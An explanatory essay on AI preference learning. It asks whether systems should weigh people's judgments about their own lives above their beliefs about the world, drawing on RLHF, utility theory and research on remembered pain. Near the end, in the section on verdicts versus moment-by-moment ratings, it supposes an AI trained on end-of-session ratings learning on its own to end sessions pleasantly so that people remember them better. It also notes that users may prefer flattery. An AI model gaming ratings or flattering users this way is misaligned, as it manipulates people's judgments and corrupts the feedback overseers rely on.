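# Should AI learn more from people's judgments about their own lives than from their beliefs about the world?

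## What the proposal is and why someone would hold it

The field of AI alignment tries to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with what people want or value. Much of the work relies on preference learning, in which developers infer what people want from their choices, ratings or comparisons, and train or steer a system accordingly. But a preference usually mixes how people find their own lives, such as whether the drive to work exhausts them, with what they believe about the world, such as what a new road will do to traffic. A driver can feel her exhaustion but not the effects of a road that nobody has built yet, and her opinion about those effects may be false however firmly she holds it.

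The proposal is that AI systems should distinguish people's judgments about their own lives from their beliefs about the world, and learn more from the judgments. It has no single author. Psychologists and economists worked out how experience differs from choice, philosophers argued about who knows best what is good for a person, and alignment researchers noticed that people's false beliefs end up in training data. Someone can accept one of these ideas and reject the others, so the proposal has more than one version.

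### Preference learning, RLHF and alignment targets

The dominant technique for training language models on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes its three stages. Annotators compare pairs of responses from a language model and mark the one they prefer, or rate a single response. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments. Developers then fine-tune the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Nobody has to write down what makes a response good, because the reward model learns an approximation of it from the examples.

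Getting from marks to values requires a theory of how people choose. The most common one, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, is Boltzmann rationality, on which people tend to pick better options but make mistakes:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

P(c) is the probability of choosing option c, U(c) is the value of what c leads to, E is an average over the possible results, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The person picks at random when β is zero and almost always picks the best option when β is large. A learner uses the formula in reverse to find the U that best explains the person's choices. But averaging over possible results requires probabilities, and these can only come from the person's own beliefs. A learner that ignores this will attribute the effect of those beliefs to U.

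RLHF is a method that leaves open the alignment target, meaning what the system ought to pursue or respect. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, follows the philosopher Iason Gabriel in treating preferences, instructions, interests and values as distinct targets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues further distinguish three kinds of preference. An elicited preference is one an annotator expresses during training. A welfare preference concerns only the person's own welfare. An all-things-considered preference also takes moral and social considerations into account. In their example, a survey asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Counting every answer equally makes sense if we care about the users' immediate enjoyment, but much less sense if we want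 a considered judgment on whether such a model should exist. They hold that elicited preferences typically provide information about what we care about, and are seldom what we ultimately care about.

Ordinary RLHF does not separate people's judgments about their own lives from their beliefs about the world. For InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained this way, annotators judged whether responses were helpful, honest and harmless. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that all of this feedback was combined into a single reward signal, which treated deep moral commitments and passing tastes alike. Ghafouri and colleagues question whether some annotators' ratings express any preference at all. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

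Even a real and stable preference can be a poor guide to what is good for a person. For example, *Positive Alignment* (2026) notes that users might prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to understanding the subject. Flattery is an awkward case for the proposal, because a user who enjoys being flattered about their essay is right about their own experience but wrong about how good the essay is.

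### Four kinds of utility

Economists met the same ambiguity long before anyone trained a language model. For Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, utility meant pleasure and pain. In modern economics it means the weight that an outcome carries in a person's decisions, and economists infer it from choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, argue that both notions are legitimate, that both are measurable, and that they come apart. Their vocabulary has four terms that matter here:

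- *Decision utility* is the value of an option as shown by what a person chooses.
- *Experienced utility* is how good or bad an experience is to the person while living it.
- *Remembered utility* is how good or bad the person later judges the experience to have been.
- *Predicted utility* is how good or bad the person expects an experience to be.

Their example is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. The right one works normally, but the left one gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, so the experienced utility is negative. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no remembered utility to learn from. He expects the same result from both toasters and is indifferent between them, which means their decision utility is equal. An AI system that learned only from his choices would rate the toasters as equally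 good for him and keep offering him the left one about half the time.

People with ordinary memories also misjudge their past and future experiences. For this reason, Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, explored whether governments could appraise policies by measuring experienced utility instead of inferring value from preferences. That is the nearest precedent for the proposal about AI. Kahneman and colleagues had already stated a reservation in the 1997 paper. They do not endorse Bentham's view that pleasure and pain are the masters of everything people do. Their analysis applies where "a separate value judgment designates experienced utility as a relevant criterion", which measurement cannot supply.

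In this proposal, judgments about one's own life are reports of what a person is living through or has lived through. They exclude predicted utility, which is a person's forecast of their own feelings. Such a forecast is about the person's own life, but it is still a belief about something that has not happened, and it can be false.

### How a preference mixes taste and belief

Decision theory has a standard way to show the mixture. The expected utility of an option a is

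EU(a) = Σₛ p(s|a) · u(s)

where s runs over the states of the world that might follow, p(s|a) is how probable the person thinks each state is if a happens, and u(s) is how good that state is to the person. The u's are tastes and the p's are beliefs. A choice, a vote or a rating depends on the sum.

Take an invented case. A town is considering a road scheme, and one resident cares only about her commute. She values a shorter commute at +10 and a longer one at −5, with things as they stand at zero. She thinks the scheme has an 80% chance of shortening her journey and a 20% chance of lengthening it. So she supports it:

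0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 8 − 1 = 7

Suppose the true chance of a shorter commute is 20%. The same tastes now count against the scheme:

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = 2 − 4 = −2

Her life and her feelings are the same in both lines. The sign flips once the chance of a shorter commute falls below one in three.

Suppose an AI system observes the strength of her support, 7, and assumes that she knows the true odds. If it keeps her dislike of a longer commute at −5, it would have to assign +55 to a shorter one (0.2 × 55 − 0.8 × 5 = 7). It would mistake her error about traffic for a strong desire for short commutes, and it would apply that desire to every later decision about where she might live or work. The strongest practical reason to separate her judgments about her own life from her beliefs about the world is that mixing them harms her in this decision and also distorts what the system learns about her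 for others.

The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes the same mixture one level further down. A shopper who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have misread the label. And a woman who gets a flu shot probably does not value being vaccinated for its own sake. She values not having the flu, and believes that the shot will help. He writes the value of an outcome o as

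V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of o, and each Impact term is the difference o makes, as the person sees it, to the expected value of some further outcome xᵢ. For the flu shot, r(o) is zero, so all of its value comes from the Impact term. If the woman learned that she was already immune, the shot would have no value to her, but she would dislike the flu as much as before.

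This makes it hard to isolate a person's tastes. The resident's −5 for a longer commute may reflect beliefs as well as taste. She might mind the drive because she thinks it is bad for her back, or because she expects to miss her daughter's bedtime. The line between taste and belief depends on how far one traces a person's reasons, and de Font-Reaulx's formula requires a good model of the person's beliefs at each level.

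People's beliefs also affect the feedback used to train AI. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes how a person labeling an AI agent's behavior may prefer one partial sequence of actions over another because she wrongly expects the trained agent to complete it perfectly. In the paper's human study, experimenters used priming to change participants' beliefs about the agent's abilities, and the participants' stated preferences shifted by a statistically significant amount. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes that when an evaluator approves of something the system did not really do, the learner should attribute the approval to what the evaluator believed had happened. The approval is then still good evidence of what the evaluator likes. The paper concedes that nobody can model such beliefs precisely.

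### Own life and other lives, evaluation and fact

Two distinctions run through all this, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. One concerns whose life is at issue, a person's own or somebody else's. The other concerns the kind of judgment, whether it evaluates something or states a fact. They cut across each other, as four remarks about the road scheme show:

| | Evaluation | Factual belief |
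|---|---|---|
| Own life | "I find my commute miserable." | "The scheme will shorten my commute." |
| Other lives | "Children's health matters more than drivers' time." | "The scheme will send more traffic past the school." |

The proposal contrasts judgments about one's own life, in the top left cell of this table, with beliefs about the world, in the bottom right. We still have to decide how AI should treat the other two cells. People hold many false beliefs about their own lives. For example, a smoker may think that smoking barely affects his health. And someone can care about the schoolchildren without being mistaken about anything.

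Everyday speech mixes the columns too. "My commute wears me out" sounds like a report of a feeling, but it also makes a causal claim, and the real cause may be bad sleep. The boundary between the rows is also unclear. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, an essay on which of the two should guide utilitarians, Tomasik (2006) separates self-directed preferences from preferences about the wider world. One of his examples of the latter is the deep ecologist who wants nature left untouched even if no human is around to observe it. That preference is an evaluation, but it is hardly about anyone's life.

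### Three versions of the proposal

In the mildest version, *weighting*, an AI system would treat every kind of judgment as evidence but give people's judgments about their own lives more weight than their beliefs about the world. This fits the view of elicited preferences as information. It leaves open how much more weight to give, and a sensible choice would depend on how reliable each kind of report turns out to be.

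A stricter version, *restriction*, counts only people's preferences about their own lives. It excludes external preferences, which are preferences about what other people do, have or suffer. Restriction is a claim about the target, so the resident's views about her neighbors would not belong in the total even if they were sincere and well informed.

The remaining version, *division*, splits the formula for expected utility between two sources. People supply the evaluations (the u's), including their evaluations of other people's lives. The best available predictor supplies the factual predictions (the p's). It could be a panel of experts, a statistical model or the AI system itself.

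The three versions treat the road scheme differently. Restriction counts the resident's support in full, at +7, because it concerns only her own commute, even though that figure depends on her mistaken 80% estimate. Division keeps her +10 and −5 but replaces her estimate with the true 20%, which gives −2. A system that used weighting would pay more attention to her report that her present commute is miserable than to her vote for the scheme. It could well notice that her vote conflicts with the traffic forecast, but weighting doesn't specify exactly what it should do next.

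Suppose she also worries that the scheme will endanger children at the school, though she has no child there. Restriction discards this worry. Division keeps her concern for the children but replaces her estimate of the danger. Weighting keeps both but gives them less weight. Restriction and division therefore give different results in the cases that matter most in politics, though both can sound like ways to remove ignorant opinion. Restriction removes altruism but keeps people's errors about their own lives, while division removes those errors if the predictor is good but keeps spite as well as altruism.

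A recent position paper, *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), comes close to separating beliefs from values in this way. It opposes aligning AI to aggregated human preferences and proposes a fixed floor of "factual accuracy, honesty, and lawfulness", with room above it for legitimate differences over values. Under that scheme, an AI would not adopt a false belief because a majority held it. But the floor also excludes some values, so the AI would not accept every evaluation people supply.

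De Font-Reaulx closes by asking whether an AI should help a person smoke if he values smoking only because he falsely believes that it has negligible effects on his health. Division favors not helping, because his own utilities count against smoking when they are combined with the right probabilities. But the formula doesn't determine how the AI should act on that answer, for example whether it should tell him the facts or quietly hide the cigarettes.

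### The argument, premise by premise

The case for giving extra weight to judgments about one's own life can be set out in four premises:

1. An AI system that serves people should care how well their lives go for them.
2. People's preferences are good evidence of what is good for them when they are pursuing their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve those interests.
3. People know their own feelings and circumstances better than anyone else does.
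4. On matters further from their own lives, people more often lack the relevant facts, or aim at something other than their own good.

If all four hold, the system should give more weight to people's judgments about their own lives than to their beliefs about the world, because those judgments are better evidence of what it should care about.

The view that an AI system should care how people's lives go is a value judgment that no experiment will settle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose an alternative, which is to align an assistant with standards that suit its role and that people would have to negotiate and agree on. On their account, a good assistant respects a person's values and leaves hard choices to the person. It would still need to know how people judge their own lives, so their approach could use much of the proposal as a source of information for the assistant.

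The link between preference and welfare comes from Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*. Cost-benefit analysis measures welfare by how far a policy satisfies people's preferences, and measures those preferences by what people would pay. They argue that preference satisfaction fails as a theory of welfare because people often want things for reasons other than self-interest, and because false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. Tomasik mentions a man who believes he wants lower taxes but would be better off in a society with higher ones. Hausman and McPherson therefore treat preferences as evidence of welfare and drop the claim that welfare consists in satisfying them. Economists can then use this evidence without a philosophical theory of well-being, as long as the people they study are concerned with their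 own interests and judge them reasonably well.

Hersch lists three conditions in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*: the person has true beliefs about the feasible alternatives, evaluates competently what is good for her, and chooses with her own well-being in view. He illustrates them with a drink that contains arsenic. A woman may drink it because she does not know what arsenic is. She may misjudge, in a moment of emotional frailty, whether death would be good for her. Or she may drink it knowingly, to convince the authorities that the water supply of millions of people is poisoned. Her choice does not show that the drink is good for her in any of these cases. The conditions also match the table of remarks about the road scheme. The condition about true beliefs concerns the right-hand column, and the condition about aiming at her own well-being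 concerns the top row. This leaves the top left cell, evaluation of one's own life, which is why the evidential view suits the proposal so well.

The evidential view only partly supports the proposal. Sarch (2015) replies that Hausman and McPherson still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or are the best evidence we have. Hersch goes further, arguing that the evidential view supports preferences no more than it supports rival measures, such as life-satisfaction surveys or life expectancy, and provides no way to choose between them when they disagree. His objection applies to self-reports as much as to choices. If the resident says that she is coping well with her commute while her blood pressure climbs every year, we can't use the evidential view to decide which to believe. We would have to find out which better predicts how her life goes, and in what circumstances.

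The claim that people know their own lives best comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues that people should judge their own good because they have the strongest interest in it and because even an ordinary person knows their own feelings and situation far better than any outsider can. When society overrules them, it must rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong or, even if right, may not fit the individual. Mill limits the argument to adults with ordinary understanding, and he does not say they are always right, only that their mistakes do less harm than letting others constrain them for their own good. Others may offer advice, even unwelcome advice, but the individual "is the final judge". A system that learned what the resident enjoys and then rearranged her life to suit would rely on Mill's premise that she knows her own life best, but go against his conclusion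 that she should decide how to live it.

Mill's claim about knowledge is empirical, and it combines several claims that need separate tests. Knowing how one feels now, remembering how one felt, and predicting how one will feel after a change are different abilities. Psychologists have raised doubts even about how well people know their present experience. The man with the two toasters is the best judge of the shock while he feels it, but anyone who watched him yesterday can predict what will happen at breakfast tomorrow better than he can.

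Mill only partly supports the claim that people judge remoter matters less well. He thinks the public is often right about rules that protect everyone from harm, because people then only have to judge their own interests, but that a majority is as likely to be wrong as right about how someone else should live. This is an argument about interfering in private conduct, and it doesn't show that the resident is bad at forecasting traffic or that her opinions about distant policies are ignorant or unstable. Researchers would need surveys and tests of knowledge to establish that for each question, and they might find that people know a good deal about some subjects.

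Division also assumes that some available predictor is more accurate than the person about the facts, and that people can recognize when it is. Tomasik thinks a person's response while living through an event should arguably count more than their earlier prediction or later recollection in working out what they prefer about it. Yet he warns that outsiders who second-guess someone's introspection "could easily be less accurate", and that the power to do so invites abuse. Whether a machine would do better is also a factual question, and the answer may differ between commute times and marriages.

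## How experience is measured and how far reports of it can be trusted

A system that gives extra weight to people's judgments about their own lives needs a way to collect those judgments and some idea of how often they are wrong. Psychologists have worked on both problems for decades, mostly by asking people about pain, mood and satisfaction. The best-documented errors arise when people sum up an experience after it is over.

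### From moments to totals

In their 1997 paper distinguishing the kinds of utility, Kahneman and colleagues gave the most exact account of what there is to measure. Its basic unit is moment utility (they write "instant utility"), which is how good or bad a person feels at a given instant. People can report it as they feel it, for example by moving a slider, and researchers can supplement the report with physical signs such as facial expressions. Zero means neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

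A drive home or a medical procedure contains many such instants. Plotting the moment utility of each one against time gives the episode's utility profile. Total utility is the value of the whole profile, and it has to meet three conditions:

- Adding a neutral stretch to an episode leaves its total utility unchanged.
- Improving any moment never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has higher total utility raises the total of the whole.

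Kahneman and colleagues prove that these conditions hold if and only if total utility ranks episodes by

∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is moment utility at time t, and v is a function that never falls as u rises and equals zero when u is zero. The formula includes v because ratings may show only the order of feelings. Someone who rates one pain 8 and another 4 has told us which is worse, but not that it is twice as bad. If equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in feeling, v is unnecessary and total utility is the area under the curve, ∫ u(t) dt. This simpler version drops the condition about replacing parts and instead requires that raising two profiles by the same amount for the same length of time never changes which is better.

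In both versions, adding a stretch of pain to an episode can never improve it. The order of the moments doesn't matter, so an hour that begins badly and ends well is worth the same as that hour in reverse.

The proof depends mainly on the condition about replacing parts, which Kahneman and colleagues say applies to feelings and not to activities. It can fail for activities, because whether a strenuous walk is a better way to spend the afternoon than reading a book depends on whether one spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. Ratings of feelings should already include this effect, since the walk will feel worse if the tennis was tiring. But *Back to Kahneman* (2024) argues that suitable episodes may be hard to find, because the measurement has to capture every relevant aspect of each moment and the episode has to be fully independent of any others it might be combined with.

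The sums are easy once the ratings exist. Suppose the resident who dislikes her commute rates her discomfort on the drive home every five minutes, from 0 to 10, and each rating holds for five minutes. On her usual road the ratings are 2, 5 and 8. Another road has the same three stretches, followed by five more minutes in calmer traffic that she rates 4. If the steps on her scale are equal, her total discomfort is

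5 × (2 + 5 + 8) = 75 on the usual road

5 × (2 + 5 + 8 + 4) = 95 on the longer road

Discomfort is negative utility, so the total utilities are −75 and −95. The usual road is better by 20 units, which is the discomfort of the extra five minutes.

### Sampling, reconstructing and summing up

Nobody can rate every instant of a life, so researchers take samples. In experience sampling, a phone or pager prompts people at unpredictable times, and they record what they are doing, whom they are with and how they feel at that moment. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, prompted people four or five times a day for four weeks. The method relies very little on memory, which is why Krueger and Schkade (2007), in *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, call it the gold standard. But it is expensive, and people miss prompts. In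 the largest of the four samples that Scharbert and colleagues analyzed, participants answered an average of 66 prompts out of roughly 112. If people are less likely to answer during an argument or a bad drive, the record will leave out some of their worst moments. It can also miss a short, intense event that falls between two prompts.

The Day Reconstruction Method replaces the prompts with a diary of the previous day. Respondents first divide the day into episodes, such as eating breakfast or driving to work, and note when each began and ended. For each episode, they then choose from menus to describe what they were doing and whom they were with, and rate how strongly they felt each of a list of emotions. Kahneman and others first gave the questionnaire to 909 working women in Texas, as *Multi-Country Evaluation of Affective Experience* recounts, and it takes 45 to 75 minutes to complete.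 Researchers combine the answers into a figure for the day:

Net affect = Σⱼ hⱼ · (PAⱼ − NAⱼ)

In Krueger and Schkade's version, hⱼ is the share of recorded time spent in episode j. PAⱼ is the average of the ratings for happy, affectionate and calm, and NAⱼ is the average for tense, depressed and angry. The result approximates the area under the curve. The diary records how long each episode lasted, so respondents don't have to account for it themselves.

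People who fill in a Day Reconstruction Method diary have to remember how each episode felt. *A Direct Comparison of the Day Reconstruction Method* reports two studies in which people rated the same moments both at the time and later from memory. Agreement between the methods varied considerably with what the researchers were comparing. A diary may describe someone's average day well but be a poor guide to how they felt at a particular moment.

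Life-satisfaction questions are much quicker to answer, taking only a few seconds each. Lucas (2018) quotes a typical one in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*: "All things considered, how satisfied are you with your life as a whole?" The answer is an overall judgment, so it doesn't show which parts of the day are bad or how long they last. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* says that people probably construct the answer only when someone asks, and may base it on their current mood. Early experiments suggested that the effect of mood could be large, since even finding a dime before filling in the questionnaire changed people's answers. But a later large-scale study found that the day's weather had no effect on reported life satisfaction.

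Krueger and Schkade compared the stability of diary results and answers to a life-satisfaction question in the same group of people. In spring 2005, 229 employed women in Texas completed the questionnaire about two Wednesdays, two weeks apart. Net affect on the two Wednesdays correlated at 0.64, and the two life-satisfaction answers at 0.59. The share of time in which a woman's strongest emotion was negative was less stable, at 0.50. Household income correlated at 0.96. For experience sampling, they found only one comparable figure, a correlation of 0.65 between people's happiness on a weekday and at the weekend.

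Part of this instability is real change, because no two Wednesdays are exactly alike. Real change explains less of the instability in life satisfaction, which should hardly change in two weeks, let alone an hour. Yet when Lucas and two colleagues asked the same life satisfaction question at the start and end of an hour-long interview, the answers correlated at only 0.62. Lucas reports somewhat higher reliability estimates, of about 0.67 to 0.75, from studies that follow people for years. Asking more questions can help. A five-item scale reached 0.82 to 0.84 in several studies that retested people after two weeks to two months, though other studies found much lower figures.

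These numbers bear on how much weight an AI system should give a report. If errors are random and independent of the truth, Krueger and Schkade explain, the correlation between two measurements estimates

r = var(y*) / (var(y*) + var(e))

where y* is the true value, e is the error and var is the variance, or spread, across people. A reliability of 0.6 means that 60% of the differences between people's answers reflect real differences and the rest is noise. Suppose that the average answer is 7 out of 10 and one woman answers 9. With nothing else to go on, the best estimate of her true figure is 7 + 0.6 × (9 − 7) = 8.2. A system that took the 9 at face value would overreact to noise, and asking her again on other days would allow it to trust her average more.

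But a reliable report can still be false. Someone who always overlooks how tense driving makes her will give the same wrong answer on both Wednesdays.

### Cold water, colonoscopies and the peak-end rule

People make consistent errors when they look back on pain. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to put a hand in cold water twice, once with each hand. Both trials began with 60 seconds in water at 14 °C. The short trial ended there. In the long trial, the student kept his hand in for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to about 15 °C, which most students still found painful but less so. Half of the students had the short trial first. They all expected a third trial and could choose which of the two to repeat.

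Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long trial. It contained all the pain of the short one plus another half a minute, so nobody who wanted to minimize pain would have picked it. The students had recorded their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14, and these records help to explain the choice. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points while the water warmed, 17 preferred the long trial. The 11 who felt little or no relief split almost evenly. In a second group of 37 students, who did not record their discomfort, 24 chose the long trial.

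Most of the students could correctly state which trial was longer, but they did not use this information when choosing. After comparing the durations, one muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." On average, the students also rated the long trial as having caused less discomfort overall, which was false.

Two regularities fit these results. According to the *peak-end rule*, people's memory of how bad an episode was follows the average of its worst moment and its final moment. *Duration neglect* means that the length of the episode makes little or no difference. Applied to the two drives home, with remembered discomfort given by the peak-end rule, they produce the following:

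| | Usual road (2, 5, 8) | Longer road (2, 5, 8, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Total discomfort | 75 | 95 |
| Remembered discomfort | (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 | (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 |

The driver suffers more on the longer road but remembers it as better. The ratings come from an earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman, in which people judged how unpleasant a stranger's experience was from a series of discomfort ratings. They judged 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8.

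In *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman tested the effect on 682 outpatients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera that can be painful. They randomly assigned patients to a standard procedure or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. The patients did not know which version they were having. The extended group rated their pain in the final minutes at 1.7 out of 10, against 2.5 in the standard group. Afterwards, they rated the total discomfort of the procedure at 4.4, against 4.9. In the extended group, 8.3% ranked it the worst of eight unpleasant experiences, compared with 14.0% of the standard group.

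The doctors also hoped that patients with a milder memory of the procedure would be more likely to return. Over a median of 5.3 years, 53% of the extended group and 48% of the standard group had another colonoscopy, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The difference became statistically significant only when the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and abnormal findings. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, describes the extended group's return rate as significantly higher without mentioning the adjustment.

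The trial is also weaker evidence than the cold-water experiment that people can remember an experience with more total pain as less painful. The extended procedures lasted only about a minute longer on average, and the patients who had them happened to report slightly less pain earlier in the procedure. Multiplying average pain by average duration gives roughly 97 for the extended group (3.5 × 27.6 minutes) and 99 for the standard group (3.7 × 26.8 minutes). The extra minute added pain for each patient who had it, but the two groups probably suffered about the same amount overall.

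In the trial, patients' later ratings correlated more strongly with their average pain during the procedure (0.56) than with the worst moment (0.44) or the last three minutes (0.33). The correlation with duration was only 0.10. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, found a similar pattern when they pooled 174 results. The peak-end average predicted people's later evaluations well, with a correlation of 0.58, but no better than the average of the whole experience. Duration had almost no effect. Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, accordingly describe duration neglect as a sign that people average the parts of an experience when they should add them up.

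If the driver remembered each road by its average discomfort, she would also remember the longer road as better, since her discomfort averages 4.75 there and 5 on the usual road. The two rules would disagree if she rated the extra stretch 6. The longer road's average would then be 5.25, worse than the usual road's, but its peak-end score would be 7, still better than the usual road's 8. It is therefore safer for an AI system to assume that people neglect duration than to assume that they follow the peak-end formula.

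Outside the laboratory the distortions look milder. Scharbert and colleagues compared 1,889 people's momentary reports over four weeks with their later judgments of their well-being. Peaks and ends influenced those judgments more than they should have, but how much depended on the wording of the question, and the best or worst week mattered more than any single moment. *How was your day?* (2020) found that ratings at the end of the day agreed fairly closely with ratings made during it, apart from a small bias toward the worst and most recent negative feelings. People seem to summarize ordinary days better than experiences such as cold water or a colonoscopy, which are short, intense and unpleasant throughout.

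### When the moments and the verdict disagree

Suppose a navigation system chooses a driver's route home each evening. It would choose the short route if it relied on her ratings during the drive, but it would learn to add five minutes of discomfort if it relied on what she says when she gets home.

A good reason to trust moment-by-moment reports over memory is that discomfort happens whether or not a person remembers it, as it did to the man who forgot his toaster's electric shocks. People also agree that duration matters when their attention is drawn to it. When Kahneman and colleagues showed people the profiles of a long and a short trial side by side, people almost always chose the short one, so the students who chose the longer cold-water trial were making a mistake by their own standards.

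A better memory can have some value of its own, and the model can include that value because an outcome may consist of several separate episodes. A safari, for example, can include the evenings spent showing slides and telling stories about it. The driver's gentler memory counts in the same way. The extra stretch is worthwhile if that memory spares her 20 units of dread over the following day, but not if it spares her only five. Once the profile is long enough to include the remembering, there is no need to let memory overrule everything else.

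The case for relying on a person's own verdict is that a life is more than a series of feelings. A woman who spends a year caring for her dying father may report misery at almost every prompt and still judge, years later, that she would not have spent the year differently. The integral of her feelings includes the misery but not that judgment. It also gives a life that goes from hardship to success the same value as one with the same feelings in reverse order, which many people would not. *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being* points out that a life-satisfaction question lets people apply their own criteria, while scores of positive and negative feeling rest on hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter for how well a life goes. A system that maximized the integral would therefore apply hedonism to everyone, whether or not they accept it.

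These arguments are about different kinds of verdict. The student who prefers the long trial is relying on an impression, and he gives it up when he sees both profiles. The daughter knows how the year felt and is judging something else. An AI system could therefore test a verdict by showing people the record of their experience. If the driver sees from the two profiles that she had forgotten the extra five minutes, the system should go by how each moment felt. If she explains that the calm stretch leaves her in a better mood for her family, the profile was too short and should have included the evening. If she likes the longer road because it passes the house where she grew up, and would take it even though it feels worse, only a committed hedonist would object to following her verdict, and she doesn't have to accept hedonism, so the system should follow it.

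Testing a verdict this way requires openness, which may spoil some benefits. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should prolong a patient's pain if the patient will then judge the whole episode less bad. Armitage objects to doing so in secret, because patients would probably think the decision to extend their pain was theirs to make. Telling them might weaken the effect, but the colonoscopy trial didn't test that. An AI system that learned from end-of-session ratings could learn the same trick on its own and end every tedious session with something pleasant.

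How often life satisfaction and reported feelings conflict depends on what the system is used to find out. Berlin and Fors (2017) prompted 252 Swedes to report their feelings during the day and also measured their life satisfaction. After correcting for measurement error and passing moods, they estimated that life satisfaction and long-run feelings correlate at between 0.78 and 0.91. Either measure would therefore usually be enough to identify who is doing badly. The choice matters more when deciding what to change, because income is much more strongly related to life satisfaction than to how people feel during the day, as Krueger and Schkade found. A system designed to raise life satisfaction would put more effort into increasing people's incomes than one designed to improve their daily feelings.

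### Can people be wrong about what they feel now?

The discussion so far has used moment-by-moment ratings as the standard for judging memory. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel challenges that standard in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008). He argues that people make gross mistakes about their current conscious experience even when they reflect on it carefully and in favorable conditions. Many believe, for example, that they see a wide area in front of them clearly, until they try to identify a playing card held a little to one side. He argues that people can also misjudge their current emotions. In one of his examples, his wife remarks that he seems angry about doing the dishes. He examines himself sincerely and finds no anger, but she may be reading his face correctly.

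Daniel Haybron, another philosopher, raises a related worry in *Do We Know How Happy We Are?* (2007). Moods, tension and low-level anxiety are diffuse, and people can stop noticing them. He compares them to the noise of a faulty refrigerator. Someone who lives with the noise may stop hearing it, then notice both the silence and a headache when it stops. Similarly, the driver might give the first stretch of her commute a 2 because she has felt slightly tense behind the wheel for ten years and no longer notices.

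Schwitzgebel's argument is less damaging to research on pain than to research on mood. He allows that severe pain is harder to get wrong than most experiences, and a rating from 0 to 10 asks for much less than a description of what the experience is like. Some outside evidence also supports such ratings. Kahneman and colleagues point out that reported pain rises in an orderly way with the strength of an electric shock, and that the pattern is similar in different people. In the first colonoscopy study, an observer estimated the discomfort of 53 patients every minute, and the patients gave no ratings until after the procedure. The peak-end average of the observer's estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own evaluations. If the patients had been badly wrong about their pain, it would be hard to explain why the observer's estimates predicted their answers so well.

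Evidence of this kind is thinner for the background moods that concern Haybron, but self-reports of mood do carry information. A meta-analysis that Lucas cites found a correlation of about 0.42 between people's reports of their own well-being and reports by others who know them. People who report low job satisfaction are more likely to quit, and people who report low life satisfaction are at greater risk of suicide. *Do We Know Whether We're Happier?* (2022) found that people who thought their well-being had improved over the past year tended to show larger gains in the ratings they had given during that year.

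But correlations show only that people who report feeling better than others, or better than before, often do. If everybody overlooked the same amount of tension and rated their day two points too high, these correlations would be the same. Haybron's doubt therefore applies most strongly to absolute claims, such as the claim that most people are happy or that a commute does no harm. An AI system would have better reason to conclude that the driver feels worse on Mondays than on Saturdays than to conclude that her Saturdays are good.

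A machine can't avoid relying on the driver's reports by reading her heart rate or her face. A racing heart may come from fear, excitement or climbing stairs, and researchers learned which bodily signs go with distress largely by asking people how they felt. Such signs can still help correct a particular report. If the driver's body shows the same pattern on the motorway as when she reports being tense elsewhere, that is a reason for the system to ask her again. Schwitzgebel's wife does much the same when she tells him he seems angry over the dishes. She can tell only because she has known him angry before, and he can then reconsider how he feels with her remark in mind.

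### Whether one person's 6 is another's 7

Different people's ratings would not be comparable even if everyone knew their own feelings perfectly. Suppose the road scheme brings two residents the same relief. One uses the whole scale, and her discomfort rating falls from 8 to 4. Her neighbor avoids high numbers on principle, and his falls from 4 to 2. A system that added up the points would count her relief twice as heavily as his.

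Kahneman and colleagues think people rate their experiences on roughly the same scale, partly because they believe the neutral point feels the same to everyone. A person who puts each hand in a separate pail of warm water, one warmer than the other, will eventually report that both hands feel neither hot nor cold, and the researchers think people can recognize the neutral point between pleasure and distress in a similar way. They also note that physicians' ratings of their patients' overall discomfort correlated at 0.67 with the patients' own ratings, which would be unlikely if each patient used the numbers in their own way.

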